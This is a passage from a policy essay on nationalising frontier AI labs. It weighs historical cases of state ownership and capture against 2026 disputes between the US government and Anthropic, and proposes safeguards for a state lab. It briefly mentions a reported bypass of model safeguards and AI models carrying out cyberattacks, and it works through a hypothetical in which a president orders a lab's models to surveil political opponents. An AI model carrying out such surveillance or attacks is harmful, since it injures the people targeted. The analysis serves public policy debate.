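American cities once did roughly what this proposal describes. In the late nineteenth century, private water, gas and tram companies bribed city councils for protected markets, and many cities eventually took over their utilities. The economist Glaeser, in *Public Ownership in the American City*, accepts that natural monopoly can explain much of this, but he finds that the public supported city ownership because it had come to associate private utilities with corruption.

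### Cities that took over their utilities

*Regime Change and Corruption. A History of Public Utility Regulation* (Troesken, 2006) compares corruption before and after American utilities came under new rules or new owners. Troesken defines corruption as the illicit sale of political influence, including bribes, jobs for supporters and regulators who grow too close to an industry. This definition overlaps with regulatory capture, though much of the lobbying behind capture is legal.

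At first the companies operated under franchises, contracts of 20 to 50 years that let them dig up the streets and capped their prices. Some promoters paid bribes to win franchises that promised monopoly profits. In 1894 the promoters of a Chicago railway paid four members of the city council $25,000 each for their votes, and others $8,000 each. In 1898 a promoter in St Louis spent about $250,000 on bribes.

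After 1900 several states let cities set gas and electricity prices themselves. Politicians could threaten a company with a ruinous price and ask for money to back down. San Francisco's supervisors had won election on a promise to cut the price of gas to 75 cents. The gas company bribed 15 of the 16 supervisors in 1906 to set it at 85 cents. Chicago's leaders hired an expert who recommended 77 cents. They fired him and paid another expert five times as much, who recommended the 70 cents they had promised voters.

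The utilities then lobbied for regulation by state commissions, which they expected to treat them better than city politicians did. Labs that ask for one federal law in place of many state ones may likewise expect better treatment. Troesken judges that the commissions kept prices well below monopoly levels until about 1940. But a study of electricity companies in 1962 found that regulation lowered prices by only 3 percent.

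Economists disagree about whether the utilities had captured the commissions from the start. Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, finds that the pattern of states' adopting regulation fits a more innocent explanation, that companies unable to move their equipment needed protection from corrupt politicians. A reply in Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* points out that private utilities invested less under state regulation, when protection should have led them to invest more.

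Most water companies went straight from franchises to city ownership. Cities owned 43 percent of them in 1890 and 68 percent in 1920. The early results were good. A federal survey in 1899 found that public water companies charged 24 percent less than private ones on average, although the large public ones offered little or no discount. New Orleans bought its waterworks in 1908, after years of muddy, unfiltered water from a company notorious for political corruption. The city installed filters at once and laid pipes to every district, and typhoid, which had been rising, began a permanent decline.

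City ownership then produced its own corruption. Troesken's earlier study of almost 90,000 workers found that in cities where politicians handed out jobs as favours, public employees earned 40 percent more per hour than similar private workers. The city gas company in Wheeling, West Virginia, employed about 20 percent more men than it needed, partly because they were useful at elections. Politicians also kept water prices too low to pay for repairs. By the late 1970s many city water systems could not meet federal quality standards, and dozens of cities privatised theirs. When Argentina privatised overstaffed municipal water companies, infant mortality fell by as much as 25 percent.

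Troesken concludes that the direction of a change in ownership matters less than the disruption, which breaks up corrupt relationships until new ones form. This interpretation is based on a few industries, and other explanations are possible. Cities that bought their waterworks probably differed from those that did not, and New Orleans might have reduced typhoid as much by paying a private company to install filters. But the cases suggest that public ownership can end one kind of capture and improve a service for decades.

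A temporary improvement could be enough for AI. If the most dangerous period lasted ten years, a state lab that decayed after thirty would have lasted long enough. But favouritism might set in sooner at an AI lab, because hardly anyone outside it can tell how carefully it tests its models, whereas residents could see muddy water and count typhoid deaths. A politician in charge of a lab would have few jobs to give away, but could offer supporters computing contracts or early access to a new model.

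A city that planned to buy a private water company could first use its powers to tax and regulate the company to push down the price. Early in the twentieth century, about a third of attempts to take over private waterworks ended in litigation. A government that regulated an AI lab it hoped to buy would also be tempted to push down the price.

### The telephone takeover of 1918

A government can also take over an industry and leave the dominant company in charge. US Postmaster General Albert Burleson had argued for a government telephone system since 1913, and AT&T, which owned the Bell telephone companies, had campaigned against one. In July 1918 Congress authorised a temporary takeover as a war measure, and the Post Office took control at the end of the month. The shareholders kept their shares, so the government controlled the companies but did not own them.

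*The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how AT&T's executives came to manage the government's takeover of their own company. The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so on 1 August 1918 Postmaster General Albert Burleson told the companies' officers and staff to carry on as before. He had expected AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, to be an autocrat interested only in profit, but soon came to rely on him as a confidential adviser. In December he handed operations to a board of four industry executives, two of them from AT&T.

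AT&T had little to complain about, unlike the steel companies that later sued over Truman's seizure in 1952. AT&T's contract with the government maintained its dividend of $8 a share, covered its taxes and protected it against losses. Janson and Yoo conclude that the government in effect guaranteed AT&T's previous rate of return while taking on all the risk.

Within four weeks of the takeover, Burleson let the companies charge new customers $5 to $15 for a connection, which AT&T had wanted for years. He cut the charge to $3.50 when the war ended. Long-distance rates rose by 20 percent in January 1919, after persistent lobbying by Vail, and local rates followed in March. The increases were worth about $50 million. The system still lost money, and the government owed AT&T $13 million, of which the company forgave $4 million.

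The war explains part of the rate increases. AT&T's payroll grew from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper doubled, so a private AT&T would also have sought higher rates, but it would have needed approval from state regulators. Courts in ten states blocked $16 million of the increases until the Supreme Court ruled in June 1919 that the federal war power overrode state regulation. A federal takeover of an AI lab might similarly exempt it from the state disclosure laws, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government.

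The takeover also helped AT&T regain its monopoly. Independent companies still had 45 percent of the market in 1913, when AT&T settled an antitrust dispute by agreeing to limit its purchases of competitors. Burleson thought competition was wasteful. He ordered rival companies to draw up plans to merge, appointed an AT&T vice-president to the committee that negotiated the mergers, and approved 34 of them. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its undersea cables with those of its chief rival, Western Union, he removed its managers and gave their work to Western Union. By 1934 the Bell companies had 80 percent of the telephone market.

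Government control was only one cause of the monopoly. AT&T's purchases had already picked up in 1917, largely because independents wanted to sell. The purchases fell after the government returned the telephones to private control, then resumed in 1921, when Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust review. Burleson had also wanted a single national system long before he met Vail. Carpenter and Moss want proof that the industry caused the shift in policy. By that standard, the mergers are weaker evidence of capture than the rate increases Vail lobbied for.

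By the spring of 1919, consumers, unions, state regulators and AT&T all wanted government control to end. The government returned the telephone systems to the companies on 31 July, and AT&T kept the connection charge.

The government never bought the telephone system, partly because of its price. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a document from the time, valued the Bell companies' physical property at about $1.2 billion, roughly a tenth of federal spending in that wartime year. It described the cost of buying the system as the main public objection to keeping it, but noted that the government could instead continue to pay the owners every year. A government that balked at the price of an AI lab might prefer the same arrangement. The lab's shareholders would then collect a guaranteed income from a protected company, which is close to what nationalisation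 in response to regulatory capture is supposed to prevent.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to take over the army's wartime bomb project. The law made the government the owner of the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Contractors such as General Electric ran most of the sites.

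The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) conflict of interest began in 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The new law required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to *History*, an account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work. The AEC therefore tried to write rules that protected the public without holding back the industry's growth. During the 1960s, according to the same account, more and more critics said the rules were too weak on matters such as radiation limits and reactor siting.

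The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave its critics good reasons to distrust it. In 1965 its experts raised an earlier estimate of the damage a severe reactor accident could do, but the commission did not publish the new figure until 1973. At hearings that began in 1972, the public learned that some of the AEC's own specialists doubted that emergency cooling systems would work. For years the AEC was the only buyer of American uranium, yet it maintained that it had no authority over safety in the mines, where radon gave many miners lung cancer.

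Congress might have corrected this sooner, but its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the AEC, promoted nuclear power as eagerly as the commission did. By 1974 supporters of nuclear power had joined the critics in wanting to divide the agency. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the law that split it, and two successors, one for regulation and one for research and development, opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

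The AEC had no shareholders, so its own profit cannot explain its leniency. Its leaders believed in nuclear power, and their budgets and reputations depended on the industry's growth. If the managers of a state AI lab also decided whether its models were safe, they would have similar reasons to release them early. Nationalisation would remove the owners' financial interest but not this bias. In the AEC's case, Congress took twenty years to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

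Dividing the AEC did not guarantee safety either. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down under the new regulator's supervision, although the AEC had approved its construction. Despite the AEC's weak rules, no commercial reactor accident killed members of the public while the agency existed. The stronger complaint against the AEC is that it withheld what it knew, so outsiders could not judge the risk.

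### Corruption and state-owned companies in 88 countries

Each of these cases concerns one country, so they cannot show how much the quality of government matters. *Governance and State-Owned Enterprises* (Baum, Hackney and colleagues, 2019), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, compared state-owned companies in 88 countries between 2000 and 2016. It concentrated on mining (including oil), energy, water and transport, where state ownership is common. It measured performance by profits, sales per worker and labour costs, and corruption by an index based mainly on surveys of perceived corruption in each country.

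The corruption index barely changes from year to year, so Baum and colleagues could not track what happened as a country became less corrupt. Instead, they estimated how well each company did after allowing for factors such as its size, its debts and economic growth, then tested whether the companies that did better were in less corrupt countries.

According to one set of estimates, if corruption in a typical country in the most corrupt group fell to the level of a typical country in the middle group, the profitability of its state-owned companies would rise from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. Their labour costs would fall from 37.6 to 32.7 percent of revenue. Private companies did better than state-owned ones on average, but the two did about equally well in countries with little corruption.

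This is useful evidence that state ownership need not make a company inefficient. But the same estimates imply that sales per worker would grow about tenfold, which is far too much to attribute to corruption alone. Countries with little corruption also tend to have better schools, courts and roads, and the estimated effect of low corruption probably includes some of the effects of these.

Profit is also a poor measure of how well a state lab would serve its purpose. A lab that delayed a model for six weeks to test it would look worse in these figures than one that released it immediately. And equal performance is a weak argument for a takeover, since the government would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to do about as well as the private owners.

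Baum and colleagues also studied reforms that the IMF had made a condition of its loans, such as audits and laws on how state-owned companies are managed. Across 31 countries, companies improved more, especially in productivity, where governments had adopted more of these reforms. This suggests that a government can improve the performance of its companies without first reducing corruption to very low levels.

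### Norway's oil model abroad

The history of the US Atomic Energy Commission supports keeping the owner and the regulator separate. Norway did this with oil in 1972, when it set up a state company, Statoil, to handle the commercial work and a directorate to oversee the industry. A ministry made policy. Development agencies later recommended this arrangement to other countries.

In *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"*, Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011) compared ten oil-producing countries that had organised the industry in very different ways, to test the advice that a state should separate its commercial, policy and regulatory roles. They concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating them. Separation worked where the state had capable institutions and politicians faced real competition. Where officials lacked the skills to regulate, combining the roles in one body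 often worked better, at least until officials acquired those skills. Leaders without serious rivals could also succeed with a single body, though that success might not outlast them.

Ten case studies cannot isolate the effect of one reform. Success in these studies also meant a productive oil industry, which may do little for the public. Angola attracted foreign companies and greatly increased its oil output under a powerful state oil company, but most Angolans stayed poor.

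The hardest cases were countries with lively political competition but weak institutions. No leader could control the whole industry, and the regulator was too weak to stand up to the state company. The United States has generally capable institutions, but its trouble filling AI posts may put it closer to this group than would be expected from its wealth. A new regulator with a few dozen specialists could end up depending on the state lab for information.

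Norway and Venezuela are the usual examples of good and bad state ownership. By the early 1980s Norwegian politicians worried that Statoil had become too powerful, and in 1985 the state took direct ownership of a large part of the company's oil interests. Venezuela nationalised its oil in 1976, and its state company kept much of the old staff and ran fairly well for two decades. After a strike in 2002 and 2003, President Hugo Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees, nearly half the workforce. The country produced around 3 million barrels a day around 2000 and well under 1 million in 2020.

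Norway and Venezuela differed in more than trustworthiness. Norway was already a rich democracy with a professional civil service when it found oil in 1969, and it kept foreign companies as partners and competitors. Venezuela had depended on oil for decades, much of its remaining oil is heavy and expensive to produce, and American sanctions later cut its sales. Still, Venezuela's state company looked like a success for longer than frontier labs have existed. Anyone judging it in 1995 would have missed the main risk, which came from a later president.

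### Why distrustful publics want more state control

In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer (2010) used international surveys to show that countries whose people trust each other less have more regulation, and that people in those countries want more state control even though they know that the government is corrupt.

"Regulation and Distrust" argues that people who expect businesses to cheat them would rather have a corrupt official in charge than nobody. Regulation then gives officials more chances to take bribes, which reduces trust further. One society can therefore get stuck with low trust and heavy regulation while another keeps high trust and light regulation. The paper's surveys fit this account but cannot fully prove it, since poverty or a history of dictatorship could produce both distrust and regulation.

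The study is mostly about regulation, but its reasoning extends to ownership. Support for nationalising AI labs may be strongest where people think worst of companies, which may also be where the government would run a lab badly. Supporters in those places are not necessarily wrong, because a corrupt government may still be a better owner than a reckless company. But a large majority for a takeover would be stronger evidence that people think badly of the labs than that the government would run them well.

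### How far these cases resemble an AI lab

The cases are a better guide to how governments behave than to what would happen to a lab, whose main assets are staff, software and rented computing power. The table compares what the state would control.

| | Main assets | Can they get away from the owner? | How quickly do they lose value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Reserves, wells and pipelines | No, though engineers can leave | Over decades |
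| Telephones in 1918 | Wires and switchboards | No | Over years or decades |
| Nuclear material | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them | Only if someone steals the material itself | Very slowly |
| Frontier lab | Staff, model weights and other software, rented computing | Yes, because staff can resign and thieves can copy files | Within months |

Oil is the weakest comparison because the oil remains when skilled staff leave. Venezuela lost thousands of experienced people, but a better government could eventually hire others to pump its oil. If a state lab lost half its researchers, its models would soon be out of date, and it would have no similar resource to fall back on. Betz and Pond (2020) point out that owners of immobile assets are especially exposed to policy changes because they cannot easily move those assets out of a government's reach. A lab's staff can leave, which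 gives the lab some protection from politicians who want bribes.

Telephones come closer because they required expertise the government lacked. A president who took over OpenAI would probably do what Burleson did and ask its managers to stay. Janson and Yoo think government operation works best when technology is fairly stable, risks are well defined and the service needs little new investment. A frontier lab meets none of these conditions. But merging telephone companies helped customers, who no longer needed two telephones to reach everyone in town. Merging AI labs would have no comparable benefit, so a minister would have less excuse for helping one become a monopoly.

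Nuclear material resembles advanced AI most in its danger and the secrecy that comes with it. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built on a project that had always belonged to the state, so its history provides little evidence about taking a company from private owners. Uranium is also easier to control than software, because inspectors can weigh it to find out whether any is missing, whereas stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place. State ownership protected nuclear knowledge much less well than nuclear material. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union while working on the wartime project, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

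Advanced chips are the part of AI most like uranium, because inspectors can count them and only a few factories can make them. A government that wanted the kind of control the Atomic Energy Commission had would probably start with chips.

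## How the US government has used its power over AI labs

An American takeover would hand the labs to a government that has already used its power over them. In 2026 it tried to force Anthropic to change its terms for military customers, ordered the company to cut foreigners off from its two newest models, and set up a testing scheme whose details it would not release. A lab's owner would need competence, public purpose, restraint and durability, and these episodes are more direct evidence of whether this government has those qualities than the cases of oil companies or telephones are.

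### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and relations were good for more than a year. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the armed forces use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person deciding on each attack. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or switch off an installed model.

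In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

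Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

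Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful while the agencies switched. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. He also barred any company that does business with the military from dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours.

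### Retaliation or a lawful response

The government's case rests on the reasonable principle that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations and might tamper with its model during a war. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly defends the Pentagon, arguing that a vendor who reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

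All of this is a good reason for the government to buy from another vendor, and Huddleston and DeHaven note that it could simply have cancelled the contract and done so. But those reasons do not explain why a defence contractor should have to stop using Claude for, say, its payroll.

Anthropic says the government punished it for criticising official policy, and the government's own conduct supports much of this account. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only detailed justification, came after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to an agreement. In court the government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could reach into an installed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hidden. By April,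 according to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

Michael's email could also have a less personal explanation. Officials may have been using the label as a bargaining tool and expected to withdraw it once Anthropic gave in. That would still be an abuse of the law, because Congress wrote it to protect military systems from sabotage. Either explanation is evidence against the government having had a public purpose. The demand itself is weaker evidence, since an official who asks to be allowed every lawful use may have no plan to spy on anyone.

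### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had labelled it under two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within about three weeks, faster than the steel companies won against Truman. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had applied the statute more broadly than its meaning allowed. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. By then the government had obeyed her first order for more than five months.

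The government did better in Washington, where the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and rejected the free speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly sets limits on its product and sticks to them is not the kind of danger the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation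 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two rulings reach different conclusions about retaliation, but both can be in force at once. The Washington decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own information systems, including where contractors use it there. Lin's ruling, which was still in effect in late September, stops federal agencies from carrying out Trump's order and stops Hegseth from cutting Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business. After Lin's August ruling, Michael declared that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. His statement was true, though it sounded like defiance, because no court had struck down the second designation.

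Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse's evidence is three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, a small number to forecast from.

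The dispute is the best evidence that American institutions can restrain a government that abuses its power over a lab. A judge blocked the most damaging measures, and officials complied. Anthropic also had plenty of support, including court briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. But the judges in Washington deferred to the Pentagon partly because the country was at war. Courts are least willing to intervene during a war or an emergency, which is also when a president would have the most reason to misuse an AI lab.

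### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The export controls of June 2026 came from a different department and show a different weakness. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the letter did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality.

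The government cited national security, specifically a concern that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. It gave the public no evidence of this. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. Lutnick signed the letter, but it is less clear who made the decision. The Cairo Review infers from the way events unfolded that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency were probably involved.

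Officials had good reason to worry about AI hacking in June. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Mythos, unlike most models, can combine several software flaws into a working attack and carry it out by itself. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. But the order was poorly suited to the problem. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may have been working on the safeguards, while an American criminal would have kept access if the company had applied the order literally.

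The government then retreated in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick said the department had reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had also agreed to proactively look for and fix security risks. But according to Bove (2026), Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. This goal is much vaguer than repairing a safeguard, and a government could use it to demand almost anything.

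The controls look more like haste than abuse, since officials who wanted to cripple Anthropic would hardly have restored its best models in under three weeks. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) describes how the administration went within a few weeks from opposing any regulation of AI to voluntary reviews, and then to effectively shutting down the most advanced models. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of foreigners' email in 2013, compares the damage to allies' trust with the damage those revelations did. Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of technological sovereignty for the European Union, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". A state-owned lab would find it even harder to persuade foreign customers that Washington would not cut them off.

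### A voluntary scheme that works like a licence

The June executive order offers labs a voluntary 30-day review of new models, provides for classified tests, and expressly rejects licensing. Kerry says negotiations shortened the review period from 90 days.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is still a licensing system in practice. A lab may decline to take part, but it knows from the June controls that the Commerce Department can restrict a model within hours. Lutnick's withdrawal notice stated that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos and Fable, so for 18 days the law had required one. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, without a formal order. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects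 early access, whatever the order says.

Under an openly enacted licensing law, a lab would at least know what standard it had to meet and how to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). It is sensible to keep detailed tests of hacking ability secret, because they might help attackers and labs could train their models to pass them. Those reasons don't justify withholding the deadlines, the general standard or the name of the official who decides.

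Secrecy also makes regulatory capture harder to detect. If officials approved an established lab's model in 10 days but held a newcomer's for the full 30, nobody outside the government could tell whether the newcomer's model was more dangerous or the established lab had better connections in Washington.

On 29 September the labs signed further commitments at the White House. These are only "morally binding", so a court could not enforce them. They may still do some good, since breaking a public promise would embarrass a company, and the government could respond with its existing legal powers. But the government would then be punishing companies for breaking rules that Congress never passed.

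None of these arrangements is durable. Trump or a later president could revoke the order, and nothing obliges a future administration to honour a moral commitment. The country can therefore easily abandon an experiment that works badly, but limits on a state-owned lab would need a firmer basis. Kerry wants Congress to replace what he calls "haphazard lurches" with a law covering model review and broader safety duties.

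### If the government had owned Anthropic

These disputes would have gone differently if Anthropic had been a government agency in 2026. The table gives a plausible version.

| Situation | What happened | Likely result under state ownership |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon wants the two prohibited uses | Anthropic refuses in public | The managers agree, or the government replaces them |
| Officials retaliate against the lab for objecting | The company sues, and a judge intervenes within about three weeks | Employees can resign or talk to the press, but the lab is unlikely to sue its owner |
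| Officials doubt a model's safeguards | The Commerce Department uses export law, and customers notice at once | Officials order a repair or withdraw the model, perhaps without saying why |

Ownership would have improved the government's response only in the last case. Officials with direct access to Fable 5 could have checked the reported flaw and limited the affected feature without banning foreigners. That assumes they had enough expertise, which their conduct in June gives reason to doubt.

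People who trust elected leaders more than chief executives may also prefer state ownership in the first case. Hegseth's complaint that "unelected tech executives" were deciding military policy is partly fair, because no voter chose Amodei. But Anthropic could only withhold one product, and the Pentagon remained free to fight as it liked. State ownership would have prevented that refusal, which at least made the public aware of the dispute.

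Private ownership also restrains a government much less when only one lab refuses a demand than when several do. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said its deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". If the safeguards were as weak as he thought, the Pentagon got most of what it wanted by changing suppliers.

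The example in the discussion of trustworthy government assumed that a bad government could make some use of private labs, but less freely than labs it owned. The events of 2026 support that assumption. Officials threatened billions of dollars of Anthropic's revenue and later disrupted its best models, each in a single afternoon, but they never got the company to allow the two uses it had refused.

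### Public trust in the government and the labs

In September 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 3,400 US adults, and only 17 percent said they could trust "the government in Washington to do what is right" "just about always" or "most of the time". The figure was 26 percent among Republicans and 9 percent among Democrats. A year earlier, under President Biden, it was 11 percent among Republicans and 35 percent among Democrats. Many people apparently answer according to who is president, so a survey taken when the government took over a lab would be a poor guide to how the public would feel four years later.

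Public confidence in AI companies was also low. *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a Pew survey of about 5,400 adults from August 2024. In it, 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The results are too close, and the questions too different, to show which people trust more. The survey also predates the events of 2026.

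Distrust has since become an obstacle to regulation. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that critics distrust both the companies and many of the safety organisations that might check on them, because some of those organisations employ former lab staff or use the labs' models for free. This distrust does not show that people want public ownership, which the Pew surveys did not ask about. Large majorities in the polls that Kerry cites want the government to regulate AI, but they might reasonably object to the government owning the companies or to Hegseth running Anthropic.

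### Control without ownership in China

The leading Chinese labs are mostly private companies, yet the Chinese state has more influence over them than Washington has over Anthropic. The Cairo Review lists the state's methods, including compulsory registration of models, cybersecurity reviews, rules on data, government contracts and the allocation of computing power. Officials can also give informal guidance that companies would be unwise to ignore. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that it leaves Beijing little reason to nationalise.

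Outright ownership might even make the labs less useful to the Chinese state. They depend on engineers who want good pay and freedom to experiment, and a lab that answered to a ministry could lose them. The Cairo Review expects the government to take formal ownership only if its other methods failed or a company became both essential and unmanageable. Even in a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing and direct instructions.

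China's government can therefore control a lab while private investors keep the shares, whereas nationalisation is supposed to give the state both. A small American equity stake would give the state shares without control. An American government that wanted only to direct the labs could copy some of China's methods without having to buy the labs. It moved in that direction in June when it used export controls, and Anthropic's shareholders kept the profits throughout.

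The more important difference between the US and China is what happens when a company refuses the government. Anthropic said no to the defence secretary, sued his department and was still selling Claude at the end of the year. According to the Cairo Review, a Chinese lab that resisted official guidance on military or security matters would give Beijing one of its strongest reasons to take it over.

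## Safeguards for a state-owned lab

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because the Pentagon did not own it. The managers of a state-owned lab would work for the government they needed to refuse. Their power to refuse would have to come from the lab's regulator, its board, its founding law or the training of its models. If these safeguards were good enough, the public might not need to trust the government so much.

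Suppose a president orders the lab to use its models to read the messages of 5,000 political opponents, including legislators, donors and journalists, and report weekly on what each is planning. If each person sends and receives 200 messages a day, the models must read a million messages a day. The same work would take 1,000 people reading 1,000 messages each, and some of them might reveal the surveillance. At 100 tokens a message (a token is a word or part of one) and $2 per million tokens, the models could do it for $200 a day.

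In 1972 President Nixon's White House counsel gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a list of about 200 opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe and later gave it to a congressional committee. A president with a state-owned lab might be able to use AI for such investigations without needing the cooperation of an official like Walters.

### A regulator separate from the owner

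Huddleston and DeHaven object that a government with a stake in an AI company is no longer neutral. Besides being reluctant to regulate the company, it may favour the company's products when it buys AI. A president can also put political pressure on the company and call it stewardship of the public's investment.

Congress could reduce these conflicts by giving ownership and safety regulation to different bodies, as it eventually did when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission. The regulator would have its own testers and apply the same rules to the state lab and its competitors. This would stop the lab from approving its own unsafe models or using safety as an excuse to hold back rivals.

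A separate regulator would do little about the surveillance order, because a model that reads messages accurately could pass every safety test. Congress could tell the regulator to look for political misuse too, but the president would probably appoint its head. A regulator that answered to Congress could report the surveillance but could not order the lab to stop it, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions.

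### The board

Congress could design a public corporation's board to resist the president. If nine directors served nine-year terms and one left each year, a president who filled every vacancy would have appointed only four of them after four years. If the president filled only three seats, and Congress, the courts, the states and scientific academies filled the others, no president could get a majority through appointments alone. The board could refuse the surveillance order and dismiss any manager who obeyed it.

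The Constitution makes such a board hard to create. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress cannot itself appoint officials who exercise significant executive authority. Other bodies could suggest names, as a congressional commission does for the head of the Government Accountability Office, but the president could reject them or leave seats empty.

Congress might avoid this problem by making the lab legally private, but if the board were truly independent, the lab might also fall outside the constitutional limits that make the surveillance illegal. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment binds the passenger railway Amtrak, partly because the government has permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

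A determined president could dismiss the directors and defend the dismissals in court later, or have an intelligence agency copy the model and run it elsewhere. Congress might have little financial leverage over a corporation funded by customers' fees, because it would not need annual appropriations. A board strong enough to block an illegal order could also block a newly elected president's lawful policies for years.

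### A charter that bans named uses

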